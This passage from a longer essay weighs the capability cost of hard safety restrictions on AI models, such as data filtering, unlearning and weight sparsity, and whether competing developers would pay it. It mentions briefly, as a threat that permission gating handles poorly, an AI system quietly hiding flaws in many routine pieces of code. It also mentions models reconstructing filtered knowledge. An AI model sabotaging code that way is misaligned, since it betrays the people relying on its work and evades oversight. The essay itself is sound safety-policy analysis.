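The most direct test is to train a model on old text and see whether it rediscovers later science. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931, partly for this purpose. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (roughly, "Can AI make Einstein-style scientific breakthroughs?"; Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) reports that such models mostly fail. One trained only on text from before 1900 did suggest, when told about the photoelectric effect, that light breaks up into many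 independent pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model got no further. The filters also let some later text through, so a model meant to stop at 1930 could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

These historical models are far weaker than the best current ones, so their failures are not very reassuring. Zhang also reports that in May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, though no document in its training data could have described how to do it. But a mathematical result can be derived from what is already written down, whereas the incubation period of a virus has to be observed. Filtering should therefore work best for facts that depend on experiments, and worst for knowledge that can be derived from what the model keeps, such as how to exploit a flaw in code that it understands.

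Developers can respond by removing the supporting facts too. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that after a trained model was made to forget a fact, the fact could often still be recovered from related knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes the same problem. When Wang and colleagues also removed selected supporting facts, the models forgot much more thoroughly and stayed useful. The equivalent for a filter is to remove more of the neighbouring subjects, so the model loses more capability.

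A wider filter that also removes supporting facts makes harm more difficult, but the protection shrinks as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs two correct inferences to recover a fact, and that removing the supporting facts raises this to six. If the model gets each inference right half the time, its chance of success falls from 25% to 1.6%. If it gets each one right 90% of the time, its chance falls only from 81% to 53%.

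### Certain of a wrong answer

Leaks and reconstruction let a system do more than its developers intended. A restriction that works perfectly can cause a different problem, *misspecification*, in which the system cannot represent the true function.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a learner allows only two possibilities, that the coin is fair or that it lands heads 80% of the time. The learner starts out thinking them equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies its belief in each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the observed tosses, then rescales the beliefs to add up to 1. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the ratio of the two beliefs is

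$$\frac{0.5^{100}}{0.8^{60} \times 0.2^{40}} \approx 4{,}700,$$

so the learner is 99.98% sure that the coin is fair. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, the ratio is above $10^{36}$. Both hypotheses are false, and more data only makes the learner more certain of the one that fits less badly. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses with each other and never asks whether either is any good.

A separate check could test whether the learner's answer fits the data. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the misfit is obvious, because a fair coin gives that many heads or more less than once in a billion tries. After 60 heads in 100 tosses it isn't obvious, because a fair coin gives 60 or more about 3% of the time. The learner is nearly certain of the wrong answer well before the check can clearly expose it.

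*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers their underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows the orders literally. But the inferring robot performs worse when its model leaves out features that people care about. An AI barred from modelling people in detail would have this problem with most human wishes.

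*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu et al., 2018) describes a person pushing a robot arm away because it is too close to them. The robot's possible goals concern only its distance from the table, so it treats the push as a correction to that distance and changes its behaviour in a way the person never intended.

Their remedy is for the robot to learn little from a push that is a poor way to achieve any goal it can represent. Suppose the push moves the arm 20 centimetres sideways and 3 centimetres down. Someone who wanted the arm lower would have pushed it straight down, so the robot should learn little from this push. In a study with people and a real robot arm, this method reduced unintended learning.

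*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) develops the idea with a robot that estimates how well the goals it can represent explain each correction. When a person pushed the arm closer to the table, a goal the robot could represent, it learned roughly the right goal. When the person was trying to keep a coffee mug upright, a goal it could not represent, the robot learned false goals under the older method and its arm's behaviour oscillated. With the new method, the robot quickly detected the poor fit and mostly ignored the push.

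Ignoring the push is safer than misreading it, but the robot still doesn't learn to keep the mug upright. Someone has to add that goal to its list or give it direct orders. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience. This suits a robot that has just found that none of its goals explain the push.

A system that can represent much more can also be confidently wrong. Zhang describes an experiment by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who gave a model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different, incorrect law for each system. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) finds that a broader view of a problem can make a wrong rule easier to describe than the right one, even when the model can represent both. The model then fails on problems outside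 its training domain, where a model with a narrower view succeeds.

Misfit is also easier to detect in a small class. A network that can fit random labels can fit almost any data, so checking how well it fits its training examples would rarely reveal a problem. The robot with a short list of goals can discover that a push matches none of them, whereas one with a very flexible set of goals would probably find a match, possibly the wrong one.

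## Would developers pay the cost under competition?

Even a restriction that works protects nobody if the leading developers don't adopt it. At current rates of progress, keeping a few specialist fields out of a language model would set its developer back by about a day, while making the model weight-sparse would set it back by more than a year. Buyers already accept cheap models that are months behind the best, and one leading company has delayed a training run by at least six weeks. But neither had to accept a system that was both permanently weaker and more expensive.

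### Reducing the tax or getting it paid

*Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) gives two responses to the alignment tax, reducing it and getting developers to accept it. It describes how researchers can reduce the tax by designing algorithms that are easier to align, or by transforming existing algorithms to make them aligned. Managers, customers and governments can persuade one company to accept the tax or help several to accept it together.

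Research has already reduced the capability lost to some hard restrictions, with methods such as gradient routing for fields of knowledge and CRANE for output formats. But some of the hardware disadvantage of sparse models is probably permanent, and no research can make a model that lacks knowledge of virology useful to a virologist.

The tax can also change as systems become more capable. Some safety problems have a lasting solution, as noisy signals did with error-correcting codes, and the tax shrinks as a share of total spending once engineers find it. But in computer security, each new feature gives attackers another way in, so the spending never stops. AI safety could fall somewhere in between, with a tax that peaks at some level of capability and then drops to a smaller permanent one. Developers might then need a high-tax restriction only until researchers find a lower-tax way to make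 systems of that capability safe. The height of the peak would matter more than the average, since rivals who could share a 10% tax forever might not manage a 1,000% tax for one year.

### A race between two developers

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and split it between safety and performance. If a developer spends $X_p$ on performance and $X_s$ on safety, it gets

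$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}.$$

Here $p$ is performance and $s$ is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so $s = 4$ means a 4/5 probability of avoiding one. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive spending is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly the results grow with spending. The exponent $\theta$ is the safety tax. When it is positive, a more capable system takes more work to make safe.

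Each developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the losers get nothing, but if there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses an amount $d$. Each developer pays a price $r$ per unit of computing power.

The main result concerns that price. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

$$s = \frac{A}{B^{\theta}}\, X_s^{\alpha}\, X_p^{-\theta\beta},$$

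so doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds of safety by $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5. If $\theta$ is 2, doubling everything lowers the odds of safety by 29%, because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19%. Dearer computing power makes developers buy less of it, and for identical developers Jensen and colleagues find that this improves safety if and only if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$. They found the developers' best strategies by computer for many sets of values, so this is a well-tested regularity of the model and not a theorem.

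The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. In the model, if the tax is above the threshold, cheaper chips alone make a disaster more likely.

A large enough subsidy to one developer makes the outcome almost perfectly safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A modest subsidy can make the outcome less safe if it goes to a developer who is only somewhat more careful than the others, because they may cut back on safety to keep up and the careful developer may not make up the difference. The result about large subsidies also assumes that a developer benefits from better performance only through a better chance of winning, which is implausible for a company with paying customers.

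Developers in this model can buy safety in any quantity, whereas a hard restriction is closer to a yes-or-no choice. The same contest can represent that choice with a few invented numbers. Suppose two developers spend equal amounts, $\beta$ is 0.5, and only the winner can cause a disaster (one of the two versions that Jensen and colleagues study). An unrestricted winner causes a disaster 20% of the time and a restricted one never does. With a compute multiplier of $M$, a restricted developer facing an unrestricted rival wins with probability

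$$\frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{M}}.$$

For $M = 1.01$, roughly the figure for filtering out specialist fields, the restricted developer's chance of winning is 49.9%. The restriction halves the overall risk of disaster, from 20% to 10%, and the developer benefits even if it cares only about the prize, because a disaster would cancel it. For $M = 100$, the developer's chance of winning is 9%, and the risk falls only from 20% to 18% because the unrestricted rival wins 91% of the time.

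With the restriction that reduces capability more, a developer's best choice depends on what its rival chooses. The table gives a developer's expected payoff when $M$ is 100 and a disaster is five times as bad as winning is good ($d = 5$).

| | Rival restricts | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restricts** | 0.50 | −0.82 |
| **Developer doesn't** | −0.18 | −0.60 |

The developer does better by restricting if its rival also restricts. Restricting alone leaves it worse off, because it gives up most of its chance of winning and hardly reduces the danger. This holds for any $d$ between 1.25 and 17. The developer never restricts below that range and always restricts above it.

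Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the race to build AI may be more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone, each side does best to cooperate if the other does too. In Carlsmith's example, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it rushes ahead alone, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither does. It has a reason to rush if the competitor is rushing, but may have none if the competitor holds back. A stag hunt is easier to resolve than a prisoner's dilemma, although each side still has to believe that the other will cooperate.

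### From a compute multiplier to a delay

Competitors notice delays more readily than multipliers, and one converts into the other. *Effective compute* is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. If a developer's effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, a restriction with multiplier $M$ leaves it behind by

$$\text{years behind} = \frac{\ln M}{\ln g}.$$

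With $g = 10$, a multiplier of 100 means two years and a multiplier of 1,000 means three. Current estimates of $g$ are higher. Epoch AI finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for software, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Multiplying the fivefold and tenfold rates gives $g = 50$.

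The hardware figure is consistent with what companies spend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Combined with the 49% yearly improvement in chips, that would buy 4.5 to 6 times as much computing power each year, though some of it goes to serving customers. The software figure is much less certain. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. That rate matters most to a developer trying to catch up.

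The table applies three growth rates to multipliers measured for particular restrictions. Each rate combines fivefold growth in computing power with software progress of 2, 10 or 50 times a year.

| Restriction | Multiplier | $g = 10$ | $g = 50$ | $g = 250$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out specialist fields | 1.01 | 2 days | 1 day | under 1 day |
| Limiting active neurons or features | 6 | 9 months | 5 months | 4 months |
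| | 20 | 16 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| Weight-sparse models | 100 | 24 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| | 1,000 | 36 months | 21 months | 15 months |

A delay of 14 to 21 months is less daunting than a factor of 1,000 suggests. Faster progress shortens the delay because each year makes up for more of the multiplier, but it also makes each year of delay matter more because the leading systems improve further in that time.

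The formula assumes that the restricted system benefits from software progress as much as its rivals do. A sparse model can also learn from better training data, so this may be roughly true if most progress comes from better data, which Epoch AI thinks is plausible. But some improvements to ordinary Transformers may not work in sparse ones. Epoch AI also points out that some gains grow with the scale of training, so a multiplier measured on small models may be wrong for large ones. In the earlier example with a lower scaling exponent, the multiplier rose from 9 to 290 as budgets grew a millionfold, and at $g = 50$ the delay would rise from 7 months to 17. If a restriction raises the loss floor, waiting eventually stops helping.

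A weight-sparse model also costs 100 to 1,000 times more to run, and waiting doesn't fix that. Its developer could accept being 14 months behind and still be unable to match the price of a rival's 14-month-old model.

### How large are the gaps between developers now?

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best commercial models, and their delay gives some idea of how far behind a developer can be and still have users. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

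Other measurements give a similar or larger gap. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the real gap larger.

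The delay formula can also convert a delay into a multiplier. At fiftyfold yearly growth, a delay of 93 days is equivalent to a multiplier of about 2.7, 177 days to about 6.7, and 8 to 10 months to between 14 and 26. The milder restrictions on activity would therefore leave a developer about as far behind as Amazon is, while a weight-sparse model would mean a longer delay than any of these.

### What buyers have accepted

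Many companies use models that are some months behind. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Each day, the models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. The investigators say companies use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

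Buyers seem to divide their work between cheap models and the best ones. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla says cheaper models can handle many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. An investor quoted in the article expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. But Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, notes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, and that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

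This is good evidence that a model doesn't have to be the best to find customers. It is much weaker evidence that a restricted model would find them, because restriction raises the price. A buyer who accepts a weaker model at a fiftieth of the price may not accept one at a hundred times the price. Buyers also like the Chinese models because they can modify them freely, while a safety restriction takes options away.

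Buyers don't seem to be paying for safety either. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Smalley, expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". If he is right, a developer can't count on customers to reward a restriction that mainly benefits other people.

A restricted model that became established might keep its customers even after a slightly better one appeared, because switching can be slow. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Unrestricted models that are already established have the same protection. A government that wanted restricted systems on the market could also support them with investment funds and subsidised computing power. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the low prices of Chinese models partly to such support, which helps their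 developers bear heavy losses.

### What developers have accepted

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". At fiftyfold yearly growth, a six-week delay is equivalent to a one-time multiplier of about 1.6.

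The true cost is probably lower, because Anthropic's research continued in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, but thinks the model behind this figure somewhat underestimates the effect. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a training run and would have spent the time refining its results anyway. Other commenters thought a fake pause was unlikely, because Anthropic would lose trust for a very small gain.

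Even if the delay was entirely genuine, it doesn't test whether developers would accept a hard restriction. Anthropic delayed once, chose how long to wait, and gave up none of the next model's capabilities. A developer that adopts a weight-sparse design takes on a disadvantage with every model and every answer. Anthropic was also ahead at the time, with Claude Fable 5.2 in first place in Raschka's comparison, so it could slow down a little without falling far behind. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead", and points out that the size of the lead limits how much time a developer can gain this way.

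*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also spread responsible practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. A reputation for safety can therefore offset some of its disadvantages by attracting talent. But rivals are most likely to copy practices that don't set them back far, so competition could easily spread data filtering, which delays developers by about a day, but would do less to spread a design that puts them a year behind.

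### Using the restricted system for a few tasks

A developer doesn't have to use the same system for everything. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* proposes keeping expensive, very safe systems for the small share of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If a restricted system costs $M$ times as much per task and handles a fraction $f$ of the tasks, the average cost per task is

$$1 + f(M - 1)$$

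times the unrestricted cost. With $M = 100$ and $f = 1\%$, that is 1.99. With $f = 0.1\%$ it is 1.10, a price increase that many customers would hardly notice. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $f = 1\%$ it is 10.99, so the more expensive sparse models would need a much smaller share of the work.

Companies already do something similar with people by giving a few trusted employees direct access to the bank account and making everyone else send a request. The proposal's examples of critical work are developing frontier models and changing a major company's database. Under the proposal, the expensive systems could also provide feedback for training ordinary ones.

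The formula includes the cost of running the system but not the cost of building it. The proposal mainly concerns safeguards that add computation at the time of use, such as having several systems check each action, and for these the omission matters little. But training a weight-sparse model to match the best dense one takes at least 100 times as much computing power, whether the sparse model then handles all of the tasks or one in a thousand. A developer could instead spend the same amount on training the sparse model as on the dense one. This would double the developer's training budget and produce a restricted system about 14 months behind its unrestricted one.

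Being 14 months behind may be a serious problem for these tasks, because work on frontier AI is among the hardest that these systems do, and a model from the previous year might do it badly or not at all. When the restricted system can't do a task, no value of $M$ applies, and the developer has to leave the task undone, give it to people, or let the unrestricted system do it. If the restricted system can handle only half of the critical tasks and the rest go to the unrestricted one, half of the danger remains.

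With data filtering, developers have to reverse the plan and give the public the restricted model and vetted users the unrestricted one, as Rathi and Radford suggest. This version imposes only a small burden, mostly on the people who have to be vetted.

Both versions depend on knowing which tasks are dangerous. Suppose 1% of tasks are, and a classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It then sends

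$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 99\% = 5.9\%$$

of all tasks to the restricted system. The average cost rises to 6.8 times the original instead of 1.99, mostly because of false alarms. The classifier also misses one dangerous task in every 2,000 tasks overall, and the unrestricted system carries those out. To bring the average cost back to about 2, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1%.

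Giving certain permissions only to the restricted system is more promising. If the ordinary system has no password for the production database, nobody needs to guess from the wording of a request whether it is dangerous. This works well for actions that require a specific permission, such as transferring money or starting a large training run. It helps less with harm that builds up through ordinary work, such as a system hiding flaws in thousands of routine pieces of code. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* accepts that risk could be spread too widely for the safe systems to be concentrated, but doesn't expect this.

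### Legal requirements

A law can change the comparison by making every developer in a market accept the same loss of capability. Consumer lending in the United States works partly like this. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. Lenders have long relied on scorecards, which add up points for facts such as missed payments, so the reasons are easy to identify. The law doesn't ban more complicated models, but it makes unexplainable ones hard to use. Local rivals must follow the same rule, so a lender doesn't lose business to them by obeying it.

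Lending is an easy case, though. Readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones on noisy records of this kind, so lenders lose little by following the rule. A foreign company also can't easily undercut them by lending to Americans under looser rules. A law that required weight-sparse language models would burden developers far more, and competitors in other countries could keep selling unrestricted ones.

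Carlsmith thinks domestic regulation is the more promising way to restrain companies within one country. Aviation and nuclear power companies already have to show in detail that their systems are safe, and Carlsmith argues that AI companies should have to convince a neutral third party of the same before going ahead. Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessment, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of development. Rules like these would favour restrictions indirectly, without prescribing a design, because a developer could more easily argue that a system is safe if it lacks a dangerous ability.

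Governments could also pay part of the cost. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the researchers behind the two-developer model, suggests that a discount on computing power for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work better than simply changing the price. To cancel a multiplier of $M$, the discount has to be $1 - 1/M$, which is 1% for filtering and 83% for a multiplier of 6. For the cheapest weight-sparse models it is 99%, so the government would be paying for almost all of the computing.

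A country that restricts its developers alone will fall behind if the restriction sets them back by more than their lead. Amodei, in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. At fiftyfold annual growth, a multiplier of 7 would erase a six-month lead, and a multiplier of 50 would erase a twelve-month lead. A multiplier of 2.7 would erase the three-month lead that Raschka measured. A national law could therefore require data filtering with almost no effect on the country's position, but requiring weight-sparse models would put its companies behind foreign competitors.

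### Agreements between rivals

An agreement that also covered competitors would remove that problem. Lifland thinks one is probably necessary anyway, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Amodei expects more from domestic measures and considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

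In the stag hunt above, each developer wants to restrict its system as long as the other does, so an agreement needs little more than trust. But that calculation assumes both put the risk of disaster from an unrestricted system at 20%. A developer that puts it at 1% would join a rival in restricting only if a disaster were at least 44 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 1.25 times. Carlsmith warns that a participant who doesn't believe in the danger may rush ahead whatever the others do, and may not even want an agreement.

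The parties also have to be able to check on each other. Some hard restrictions are easy to inspect. For example, an evaluator with access to a model's weights can count the zeros in minutes, without having to judge the model's intentions. Data filtering is harder to verify, because the evaluator has to see the training data and confirm that the developer trained on nothing else. Neither inspection would reveal a second, unrestricted model kept elsewhere. To rule that out, the parties would have to track large concentrations of computing power, which Carlsmith considers a real source of leverage because advanced chips come from a very specific supply chain. The same control could also concentrate power over AI in the hands of whoever runs it, which is one of Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint.
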